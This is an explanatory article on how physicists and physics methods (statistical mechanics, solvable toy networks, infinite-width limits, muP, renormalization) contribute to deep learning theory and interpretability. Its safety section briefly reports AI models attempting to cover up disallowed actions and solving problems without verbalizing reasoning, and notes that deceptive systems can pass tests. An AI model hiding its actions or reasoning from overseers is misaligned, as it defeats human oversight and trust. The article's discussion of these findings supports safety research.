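# Physicists and physics methods in AI interpretability and deep learning theory

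## Networks, training and the tools physicists bring

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called neural networks learn tasks from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Most current AI systems use it, but nobody can fully explain why it works as well as it does. Researchers in deep learning theory look for mathematics that predicts how networks learn and how well they will perform. Interpretability researchers study trained networks to work out what happens inside them. People trained in physics have played a large part in both fields since at least 1982. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes how John Hopfield that year used the physics of spin glasses, which are unusual magnetic materials, to build a network that recalls memories. Some later physicists founded AI companies or went into AI safety. Judging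 what their physics contributed takes a little background in both physics and deep learning.

### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The calculation runs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which feeds into the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The weights, also called parameters, hold everything the network has learned, and a large language model can have hundreds of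 billions of them.

Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a procedure for lowering it. Take the smallest network possible, with one weight *w* that multiplies one input. The only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. Start with *w* = 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, and if the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight: 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising the weight will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope by a small multiple of it, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

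new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* gradually closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

Large networks learn the same way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the training data, so the slopes are slightly off and the weights jitter as the loss falls.

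Anyone who runs the training can record every weight, activation and slope at every step, a completeness that biologists can't achieve when they study a cell. Simon and colleagues say training is hard to understand because it is complex. The equations fit on one line, but billions of weights interact through them. The fourteen researchers nonetheless think a physics-like theory of training is taking shape, and they propose to call it learning mechanics.

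### Why ignorance of the inside is a safety problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word misalignment for a system's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms. Training can produce misalignment because gradient descent adjusts a network to lower the loss, and many different internal mechanisms can do that. Two networks with the same training score can therefore work differently inside and behave differently in situations the training data didn't cover.

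Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for worrying about this opacity in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He repeats a colleague's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers choose the conditions and the mechanisms emerge by themselves. If developers cannot see the mechanisms, they cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Testing from outside helps, but it is weakest at detecting deception, because a deceptive system would also behave well in the test. Amodei compares such testing to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He also concedes that opacity makes the danger hard to prove.

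Some of that is out of date. By December 2026 there were real incidents to investigate. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, lists cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by AI models to cover up disallowed actions. The update also gives another reason to study the inner workings of models. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but newer models need to write less of it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

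The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that developers understand little about how their models work, and the second edition, a year later, still described the inner workings as poorly understood. The most direct approach to this problem is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the features and circuits inside it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as an edge in an image or a mention of a city in a text. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out some step of the computation. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they are combined.

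Researchers have scaled back their ambition to decode whole networks this way. Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering to problems where it could check its progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Lindsey reports a similar turn at Anthropic, towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that a complete list of a network's weights, although it predicts everything the network will do, is no use as an explanation for many open problems. Physicists met the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a room would completely describe the air, but a reader would not learn from it that the room is warm.

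### The physics, on a magnet

Statistical mechanics derives the properties of a bulk material, such as its temperature, from the statistics of its many interacting parts. A magnet can illustrate nearly all of the field's vocabulary.

The Ising model, which the German physicist Wilhelm Lenz invented in 1920, represents a piece of iron as a grid of atoms. Each atom is a tiny magnet, or spin, that points either up or down. Each pair of neighbours adds less to the total energy if the two spins agree than if they disagree, so the energy is lowest when all the spins point up or all point down.

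Heat disturbs the order by jostling the atoms at random, and the temperature, T, sets how strongly this jostling competes with energy. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of an arrangement with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Suppose two neighbouring atoms have energy −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree. At T = 0.5 they are about 55 times as likely to agree as to disagree. The ratio falls to 7.4 at T = 1 and 1.2 at T = 10.

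So far this favours order at any temperature. But disorder has numbers on its side. Of all the ways to arrange 100 atoms, exactly one has every atom up, while about 10^29 have fifty up and fifty down. Free energy puts the two considerations into one quantity:

F = E − TS

Here S, the entropy, is the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. The magnet settles into the kind of state with the lowest free energy. In a simplified magnet, every atom interacts equally with every other, with strengths chosen to make the energy −50 when all 100 atoms are aligned and 0 when they split evenly between the two directions. The entropy is 0 for the aligned state and about 66.8 for the even split. At T = 0.5 the aligned state has free energy −50 and the even split has −33.4, so the material is magnetic. At T = 2 the figures are −50 and −133.6, so it is no longer magnetic.

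Physicists track the partly aligned states between these extremes with an order parameter, a measurable quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. For the magnet it is the magnetization, the majority's lead as a share of all atoms. In the simplified magnet with infinitely many atoms, the magnetization is 0.96 at T = 0.5, 0.53 at T = 0.9, 0.17 at T = 0.99, and exactly zero from T = 1 upwards. This change at T = 1 is a phase transition. The magnetization falls to zero continuously but ever more steeply and then stays there, which leaves a sharp corner in the curve.

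The corner exists only in the limit of infinite size. With finitely many atoms, every average comes from a finite sum of smooth exponentials, which has no corners. A hundred atoms give a rounded bend, but a cubic centimetre of iron has nearly 10^23 atoms, and its bend is too sharp for any instrument to distinguish from a corner. Because a sudden change in one system of one size proves little, a physicist who suspects a phase transition checks whether the change sharpens as the system grows.

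### From magnet to network

Applying this to networks requires a dictionary between physics terms and their network counterparts. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review of the field, provides one. Its main entries are below, along with the places where the match is loose.

| Magnet | Network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | Weights | A spin has two values; a weight can take any value |
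| Energy | Loss | The loss depends on the training data and can change with the training procedure |
| Temperature | Jitter from training on random batches | The jitter is stronger in some directions than others and depends on the current weights |
| Entropy | Volume of weight settings with about the same loss | Rescaling weights can change how wide a solution looks without changing what the network computes |
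| Infinitely many atoms | Vastly more weights than the task needs | Real networks are finite |

The temperature row is the most problematic. A magnet held at a fixed temperature settles into the Boltzmann distribution, and most of the convenient results assume this distribution. A network in training need not settle into one, as Huang and Deng acknowledge, because the jitter is uneven. The dictionary is a good source of guesses, but a result about magnets has to be derived again or tested before it can be applied to networks.

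### Four habits

Physicists also brought a way of working, which needs no dictionary.

Physicists solve a simplified system first. Lenz gave his model of a magnet to a student, Ernst Ising, who in 1924 solved the easiest version, a single line of atoms. This version has no phase transition at any temperature above zero, and Ising wrongly concluded that the model would have none in higher dimensions either. Rudolf Peierls proved in 1936 that a flat grid has one, and Lars Onsager solved the grid exactly in 1944. Starting with a simplified system is a sound habit, but the simplification can remove the effect being studied, as Ising's did even though his calculation was correct.

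Physicists often make a problem easier by taking a limit. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles, and it describes the air in a bicycle pump very well. The equivalent for neural networks is a layer with infinitely many neurons, where no single neuron's contribution matters and the mathematics becomes manageable.

Physicists often measure a regularity before they can explain it. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in old astronomical tables, and most of a century passed before Isaac Newton derived them from gravity. A regularity that has been measured but not derived is called a phenomenological law. Simon and colleagues list others, including Boyle's, Hooke's and Ohm's laws. They also caution that most bulk quantities obey no simple law, which is useful to know when looking for such laws in neural networks.

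Physicists also ignore details that don't affect the behaviour they are studying. Whether water flows smoothly through a pipe or becomes turbulent depends on the pipe's width and the water's speed, density and viscosity, but only through one combination of the four, the Reynolds number. Oil in a different pipe with the same Reynolds number will flow in the same way. Coarse-graining methods give a systematic way to find which details can be ignored. When very different systems share the same large-scale behaviour, physicists call this universality.

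This last habit is the least suited to safety research. Averages over billions of weights can predict a network's loss very well and still miss a rare circuit that produces deceptive answers, and that circuit may be the only detail a safety researcher cares about. Simon and colleagues accept a version of this point. They expect learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology, and they doubt that the physics alone can answer questions about meaning.

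### What different evidence can show

Claims about the value of physics here rest on very different kinds of evidence. Calculations provide the most certain evidence, but they also depend the most on their assumptions, which real networks may not meet. For example, theorists can solve a network exactly if they approximate it as linear in its weights. But the internal features of this approximation do not change during training, so the solution cannot explain how real networks acquire theirs.

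Controlled experiments on small networks can establish causes, because the experimenter can change one factor, retrain the network and observe the result as often as needed. Such experiments don't show whether the same cause operates in a large commercial model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that many of the striking effects researchers study do not appear in practical settings.

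Measurements on large models avoid that objection because they concern the systems people use. They establish that a regularity holds over the range measured, but seldom reveal why. For example, a large model's loss falls along a predictable curve as its size, data and computing power grow, but no theory can yet reliably use the data and the network's design to predict how steep the curve will be.

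The historical record of careers, prizes, companies and institutes can show that physicists took part in this work, and their own accounts sometimes show which ideas they took from physics. It cannot show what would have happened if computer scientists had been in their place.

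## Theory of networks simple enough to solve

Nobody can solve the training equations of a real language model on paper, so theorists solve them for networks that leave out most of the complications. Physicists have done this since the 1980s. A simplified network is useful if it still reproduces a puzzling behavior of real networks.

### Two weights

One of those puzzling things is that networks often learn in steps. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time, drops quickly, then flattens again. The smallest network that behaves like this has two weights. The first multiplies the input by *a* and the second multiplies the result by *b*, with no nonlinear function in between, so an input of 1 gives an output of *ab*. If the correct output is *s*, the loss is

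L = ½(s − ab)²

Gradient descent with very small steps turns training into continuous motion:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, however large the error. If they start equal they stay equal, because the two equations are then identical. The output depends only on the product u = ab, and the product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Since a² and b² both equal u,

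du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population with limited food. Growth is slow at first, fastest halfway, and slow again near *s*. Starting from u₀, the product reaches half of *s* at time

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.33 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. The strong pattern goes from 10% learned at time 0.97 to 90% at time 1.70, when the weak one is only 3% learned. When a network learns both, its loss drops, levels off and drops again.

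A network with one weight doesn't learn in steps. Its equation is dw/dt = s − w, so if the weight starts at zero, the network has half learned every pattern by time 0.69, whatever the pattern's strength s. The steps therefore come from depth, even though two multiplications in a row can compute only what a single one can.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, showed that much larger linear networks can reduce to many copies of this one. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, the patterns don't interact, and each follows the equation above. They also tested the formula on two networks that break its assumptions, a linear one trained from small random weights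 and a nonlinear one. Both were trained on 32 items whose features followed a family tree. Both learned somewhat later than the formula predicts, but their learning curves were reasonably close to the predicted ones. They warned that the nonlinear network's agreement with the formula probably depends on the task.

The derivation also uses Noether's theorem from physics, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. Multiplying *a* by any nonzero number and dividing *b* by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, and as a result a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Simon and colleagues report that researchers have since used the same reasoning to find conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, though the randomness of ordinary training makes these quantities change slightly and predictably.

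### Counting the solutions

An older tradition ignores how training proceeds and counts the weight settings where it could end. Hopfield's 1982 memory network, with its simple rule for setting the weights, can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner (1987) calculated how many patterns the best possible weights could store. The conditions on each neuron's incoming weights are separate, so the problem reduces to a single neuron.

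When a neuron with N weights must give prescribed yes-or-no answers to P random inputs, each setting of the weights is a point on a sphere, and each input rules out the half of the sphere where the neuron answers wrongly. Physicists call the fraction of the sphere left after all P inputs the Gardner volume, and its logarithm is an entropy, like the magnet's. For large N, the typical volume shrinks to zero at P = 2N, so a neuron with a thousand weights can memorize about two thousand random answers. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the limit falls to about 0.83N, according to *Neural networks*, a 2023 review by Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues. Correlated patterns raise the limit.

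Gardner used the replica method from spin glass theory. It averages over *n* copies of the system and then lets *n* go to zero, which makes no literal sense for a number of copies, but the answers were right. Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, notes that mathematicians later proved many of them, and *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) points out that Thomas Cover got the same 2N from a purely geometric argument.

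Cover's formula also applies to neurons with a finite number of weights. The change from fitting to failing gets sharper as that number grows, as expected of a phase transition. A neuron with 100 weights can fit 180 random answers about 93% of the time and 220 about 9% of the time. With 1,000 weights, it can almost always fit 1,800 and almost never 2,200.

This is average-case theory, unlike classical learning theory, which gives worst-case guarantees. A guarantee that covers every possible set of answers holds only up to P = N, half the neuron's typical limit.

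Memorizing random answers is a poor model of learning, so physicists study generalization by having a second network, the teacher, supply the answers. The teacher's weights are fixed and hidden from the student network. If teacher and student are single neurons, the student's accuracy on new random inputs depends only on the overlap R, which is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The chance of a wrong answer is arccos(R)/π, which is 50% at R = 0, 14% at R = 0.9 and 4.5% at R = 0.99. R is an order parameter like the magnetization, and the theory predicts how it grows with the number of examples.

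Gabrié and colleagues describe two limits of this tradition. Extending the calculations to deep networks whose layers are all wide remains a major challenge. The calculations also count all solutions equally, although training is more likely to reach some than others. For a neuron with two-valued weights, nearly all solutions are isolated from one another, yet numerical evidence suggests that successful algorithms end up in rare regions where solutions are close together. A correct calculation about the typical solution can therefore describe networks that training never produces.

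### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists can bring training back into the analysis by giving a layer infinitely many neurons. The network's behavior then depends on how it adds up the neurons' contributions. Suppose the output is a sum over *n* neurons with random starting weights. Most of the contributions cancel, and the sum is about √n in size, so the traditional choice is to divide it by √n.

Training can coordinate the neurons' changes so that they add up instead of cancelling. With n neurons, each one's contribution then has to change by only 1/√n to shift the output by 1. That is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, and it approaches zero as the width goes to infinity. In this limit, which theorists call lazy training, the network learns its task while its internal features stay as random as they were at the start.

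A lazy network is linear in its weights, and theorists can solve its training exactly when the loss is squared error. The solution uses the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The kernel measures how far a training step on one example moves the output on another, and in the lazy limit it stays fixed during training. The theory predicts the test error of lazy networks accurately, but it often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need, because they can learn useful features, unlike lazy networks.

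Dividing by *n* instead of √n means that each neuron's contribution has to change by about 1 to shift the output by 1, at any width. This is rich training, and it is much harder to solve. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that shows both kinds of training in one finite network. A student network with 200 neurons learns from a teacher network with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the student's neurons grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. They barely move when the multiplier is 300 times larger, although the loss still falls.

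Huang and Deng write that the field has moved from lazy networks to rich ones since the last comparable survey, in 2020. Much of the newer work uses dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of all the other neurons on each neuron with a self-consistent average and follows that average through training. They compare the change from lazy to rich to a magnet settling into one direction, but they call it a crossover, and whether it is ever sharp depends on the model. They see the effect of finite width and finite data as the main frontier.

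The best-known attempt to describe networks of finite width is *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, based on work with the mathematician Boris Hanin. They use perturbation theory, as particle physicists do, solving the infinitely wide network first and then adding corrections in powers of 1/width. Each layer contributes a correction of about 1/width and the corrections accumulate, so the ratio of depth to width determines how far a network is from the infinite limit. A network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons has a ratio of 0.01. When the ratio is close to zero, the network is lazy. When it is small but not negligible, features begin to change and the expansion still works. When it is large, the result varies greatly with the random starting weights and the expansion breaks down.

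That figure is only a rough guide to a language model, because language models have shortcuts around their layers and the ratio matters most in networks without them. In this approach, too, feature learning is a correction that disappears at infinite width, because Roberts and Yaida use the lazy scaling, whereas it remains under the rich scaling.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The rich limit has produced the clearest practical result in this area. Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate before training starts, and finding good ones takes many trial runs, which are too expensive on the largest models. They could instead tune a small copy and reuse its settings, but the best settings change with the model's size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, reported that the best learning rate for an image classifier shifted roughly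 tenfold as the network widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer.

A linear network with one hidden layer of *n* neurons shows why. In the usual set-up, its first-layer weights start at a size of about 1 and its second-layer weights at about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of each neuron's first-layer weight to its second-layer weight. This changes the output by the same multiple of the sum of the *n* squared first-layer weights, which is proportional to *n*. With 8,192 neurons instead of 256, the same step changes the output 32 times as much.

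Lowering the learning rate for every layer stops the blow-up, but layers that were never blowing up then learn too slowly. In a language model, one of these is the embedding layer, a table that holds a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Maximal update parameterization, or µP, changes the starting weights and learning rate of each kind of layer differently with width, so that each layer's effect on the activations stays about the same. In the linear example, the second-layer weights start at about 1/n, and the learning rates are proportional to *n* for the first layer and 1/n for the second. With µP, the learning rate that was best at width 128 was also best at 8,192.

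Simon and colleagues trace the extension of the rich limit to deep networks both to Yang and Hu and to the physicist Mario Geiger and his colleagues. Physicists deserve only part of the credit, since Yang trained as a mathematician.

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The team searched for settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train the large one. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model retrained with the original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size.

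The team reported two flaws in the comparison. The retrained model used a different attention mechanism by mistake, and the µP model ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging otherwise. Some of the gain may come from these differences. A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives a cleaner comparison. The team repeated the whole tuning process 25 times with equal computing budgets. Tuning a quarter-width model with µP gave a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly, and the bad runs were much less bad. Copying settings without µP made training diverge.

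None of this explains why the method works so well. The small model has to be wide enough that its best settings have stopped changing as width grows, yet narrow enough that a larger model still does better. *Tensor Programs V* called this a theoretical puzzle and left it open. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (Hayou, 2025) proved that the best learning rate for deep linear networks converges at infinite width. Such a proof doesn't solve the puzzle, because the learning rate might converge too slowly to be useful.

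Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, derived a condition for when transferring hyperparameters from a smaller network beats tuning the large one directly. Suppose the gap between the best loss at width n and its infinite-width value shrinks as n^(−α), and the gap in the best hyperparameters shrinks as n^(−β). Near the optimum, the extra loss from wrong hyperparameters is proportional to the square of their error, so it shrinks as n^(−2β). Transfer beats direct tuning if this extra loss shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires β > α/2. They also built an artificial task where µP fails in practice, because the best learning rate looks stable up to a width of about 8,000 and then jumps. They suspect that in language models, a few directions of weight change account for most of the fall in loss and look the same at every width,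 and that these directions therefore determine the best hyperparameters. Their measurements fit this idea for the Adam optimizer, but less well for the newer Muon. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) treats the longer training of larger models as a major remaining difficulty.

The derivation of µP assumes that the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. Real runs take far more steps than the network has neurons in a layer, and real datasets grow with the model. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) reports the most awkward result for the theory. For GPT-style models trained with a variant of Adam, µP differs from standard practice in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tried all sixteen combinations. Nearly all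 the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, and making that change alone to the standard set-up essentially matched µP. Yang and colleagues had identified in 2022 that the embedding layer's learning rate was too low, so the theory did lead to the change that helped, but the other three changes it prescribed hardly mattered in these experiments.

### The case for a general theory

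Simon and colleagues published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* in April 2026. They give five kinds of evidence for the claim in the title: solvable networks, informative limits, simple laws found by measurement, the understanding of training settings (with µP as the main example), and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

Their measured laws include the curves that relate loss to model size and a less famous law about curvature. In a valley with loss ½hw², where *h* is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies *w* by 1 − ηh. If *h* is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on their whole dataset at each step, the curvature in the steepest direction typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists have since explained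 why it stays there, but why it climbs in realistic networks is still an open question.

Much of this work is based on a belief that the fourteen researchers call the Discretization Hypothesis. An engineer who simulates a bending beam divides it into a mesh, and a finer mesh gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. Under the hypothesis, a real network similarly approximates an ideal infinite one, and its finite size usually makes it worse but saves computation. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would falsify the hypothesis.

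Some evidence fits the hypothesis. *Tensor Programs V* trained GPT-3-style networks of widths from 256 to 32,768 with µP, and the wider ones did at least as well at almost every point in training, though with only one run per width. But the hypothesis is hard to refute. Large learning rates, which are a finite-size effect, steer training towards flatter parts of the loss and sometimes improve generalization. An infinitely fine training process with an added penalty on curvature has much the same effect, though, so the benefit of large learning rates is not a counterexample. Feature learning at finite width is not one either, because it also happens at infinite width in the rich limit. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

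They also answer objections they expect, including that capable people have tried for decades and failed. They reply that successful deep learning is recent, that it gives theorists far more to measure, that many more people now work on it, and that most sciences took decades to develop. These replies show that past failure isn't decisive, but they give no positive reason to expect success. µP and the curvature law, both from the 2020s, are better reasons to expect it.

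Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are too simple to help explain language models. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, and µP supports this. Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments complicate this answer by showing that a partial theory can produce good recommendations even when its assumptions are false.

They reply to the complaint that only a model's high-level behaviour matters by saying that deep learning needs a psychology to study a model's capabilities, personality and goals, as well as a physics and a biology. This division of labour is sensible, but most of what worries safety researchers falls under psychology, two levels away from the physics.

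The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight needs a theory humans can read. The second point is a forecast without evidence. The third is a good reason to want a readable theory, but an AI system could write one.

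*Quick Paper Review*, an independent assessment on the forum LessWrong, also found this the weakest of the replies. The reviewer thought the paper made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful, and noted that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm inside a particular network or of auditing one. The reviewer accepted µP as the notable exception, but said experiment or a simple toy model would have been enough to find it. This is a fair criticism of the heavy mathematics, but hardly of physicists, who have long recommended toy models.

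Simon and the reviewer gave conflicting accounts of how much µP matters in industry, and neither offered documents. Simon told Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, that developers used µP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it now shapes how people think about scaling. The reviewer had heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind were no use for large language models.

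A commenter on the review argued that if good theories of the learning process explain so little about the best models, the field is probably missing a theory of data. The reviewer doubted that such a theory would be any more useful, and Simon and colleagues think the field needs theories of both learning and data. The solvable models give the commenter some support. Gardner's calculation uses random data, and the two-weight formula can't predict when a network will learn a pattern until someone has measured the pattern's strength in the data.

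## Renormalization and the search for the right level of description

Theorists can solve a network exactly only when its parts interact in a simple way. For harder systems, physicists can remove the parts a few at a time. Each removal leaves a coarser system that behaves the same way at large scales, and renormalization tracks how the description changes at each step. Some physicists hope to do the same with trained networks, replacing billions of weights with far fewer variables that explain what the network does.

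### Removing every second magnet

The easiest system to renormalize is Ising's single line of atoms. Write each spin as *s* = +1 for up or −1 for down. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours favour agreement relative to the jostling of heat, and each pair of neighbours multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^(K s₁s₂). In a row of three spins, the middle one interacts only with the two outside it. To remove it, add up the contributions from its two possible states:

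e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree. The outer spins therefore behave like direct neighbours with a new coupling K′, where e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. A little algebra turns this into

tanh K′ = tanh² K

In a chain with K = 1, neighbours are 7.4 times as likely to agree as to disagree. Removing every second spin leaves a chain with K = 0.66, where the ratio is 3.8. Repeating this gives K = 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. The shorter chains are exact, so any question about the surviving spins has the same answer as in the original chain.

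The coupling stays the same only if it is zero or infinite, and physicists call such values fixed points. At any temperature above absolute zero, the coupling K moves towards zero, where the spins are independent. This is why Ising found no phase transition. In a very cold chain with K = 5, the coupling takes thirteen steps to fall to about 0.5, so the spins tend to align over thousands of atoms, but not over an entire infinite chain.

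On a flat grid each spin has four neighbours, and removing one couples spins that were not coupled before. After a few steps, distant spins interact directly, so the description is more complicated than the original. Physicists therefore approximate, for example by replacing each two-by-two block with a single spin. If the starting coupling is above a critical value of about 0.44, it grows with each step and the grid is magnetic. Below that value, the coupling shrinks. At the critical value, the grid looks statistically the same at every scale.

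Near that point, a small difference from the critical temperature doubles each time the blocks double in width, so after ten doublings it is about a thousand times larger. Many other details, such as a weak extra coupling between second neighbours, mostly shift the critical temperature, and the rest of their effect shrinks with each step. Physicists call a detail relevant if it grows under coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks.

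This explains universality, in which systems with different irrelevant details can approach the same fixed point and then share the same large-scale behaviour. Near the critical point, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the difference from the critical temperature. The magnetization of a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down shrinks with the same power near its own critical temperature.

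### What the Boltzmann machine mapping proves

Deep networks also seem to discard detail, since their early layers often respond to edges in an image and later ones to whole objects. Mehta and Schwab tried to make this resemblance to renormalization exact in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014). The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls their paper very influential.

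They worked with restricted Boltzmann machines, early networks that learn to imitate their training data. Each machine has visible units *v*, which hold the data, and hidden units *h*, with connections only between the two groups. An energy E(v, h) sets the probability of each arrangement of the units, as in a magnet. Training adjusts the weights until the visible units produce arrangements with the same frequencies as the data. A deep version stacks several machines, each trained on the hidden units of the one below.

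The physicist Leo Kadanoff had devised a renormalization scheme that also adds hidden spins. A function T(v, h) couples them to the original spins, and summing over the original spins leaves a description of the hidden ones. If H(v) is the energy function that describes the data, Mehta and Schwab's mapping is

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

With this substitution, Kadanoff's coarse-grained spins and the machine's hidden units have the same energy function. The machine reproduces the data exactly if it also meets what physicists call the trace condition, which requires e^(T(v, h)) to sum to 1 over all hidden arrangements for every visible arrangement.

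The algebra is correct, but it applies to every Boltzmann machine, trained or untrained, with any number of hidden units, so it can't explain what is special about a network that has learned useful features. For example, if the data come from a spin chain with K = 0.66, we can build a machine with a hidden unit between each pair of neighbouring spins, coupled to both with strength 1. By the calculation above, summing over the hidden units gives back the original chain exactly, so the trace condition holds. But there are as many hidden units as visible ones, and they also form a chain with K = 0.66, so the machine models the data perfectly without any coarse-graining.

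Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated snapshots of a 40-by-40 magnet just above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, although the network's design included no information about which spins were close together. From the 25 units in the top layer, the network could roughly reconstruct the large-scale pattern of a snapshot.

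This result is only suggestive, because the training included a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, and Mehta and Schwab set it high enough to prevent every unit from connecting to every other. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a network limited to a few connections is likely to group neighbouring spins whether or not it is renormalizing. A stronger test would have compared the couplings between hidden units with those that renormalization predicts.

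### The dispute with Lin and Tegmark

In 2016 Henry Lin and Max Tegmark objected that matching the free energy of two systems, the usual meaning of exact renormalization, doesn't make a network learn the data. Their counterexample works even with one spin that is equally likely to be up or down. If each state has a weight of 1, the total is 2. Suppose a hidden spin is added, and each combination with the first spin up has a weight of ¾, while each with it down has a weight of ¼. The total is still 2, so the free energy is the same, but the first spin now points up with probability ¾ instead of ½.

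Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that matching free energies is not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the trace condition, which the counterexample violates because the sums over the hidden spin are 1½ and ½ instead of 1 and 1. They admitted that a typographical error in their 2014 paper, which presented the two conditions as equivalent, might have caused the misunderstanding.

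In the final version of their criticism, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick accepted the clarification but not the conclusion. Two systems that don't interact also satisfy the trace condition, so by that standard one would count as a renormalization of the other. A restricted Boltzmann machine can't avoid learning in quite this way, because its visible units aren't directly connected and it needs the hidden units to produce their correlations. But the example still shows that satisfying the trace condition isn't enough to make something renormalization.

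Lin and colleagues' deeper objection is that renormalization starts from a decision about what matters, such as the magnetization. A network learning from unlabelled data isn't told what matters. They therefore consider renormalization closer to supervised learning, where the labels determine which information to keep. Schwab and Mehta successfully defended their equation, but the objection undermines the larger claim that it explains why deep learning works.

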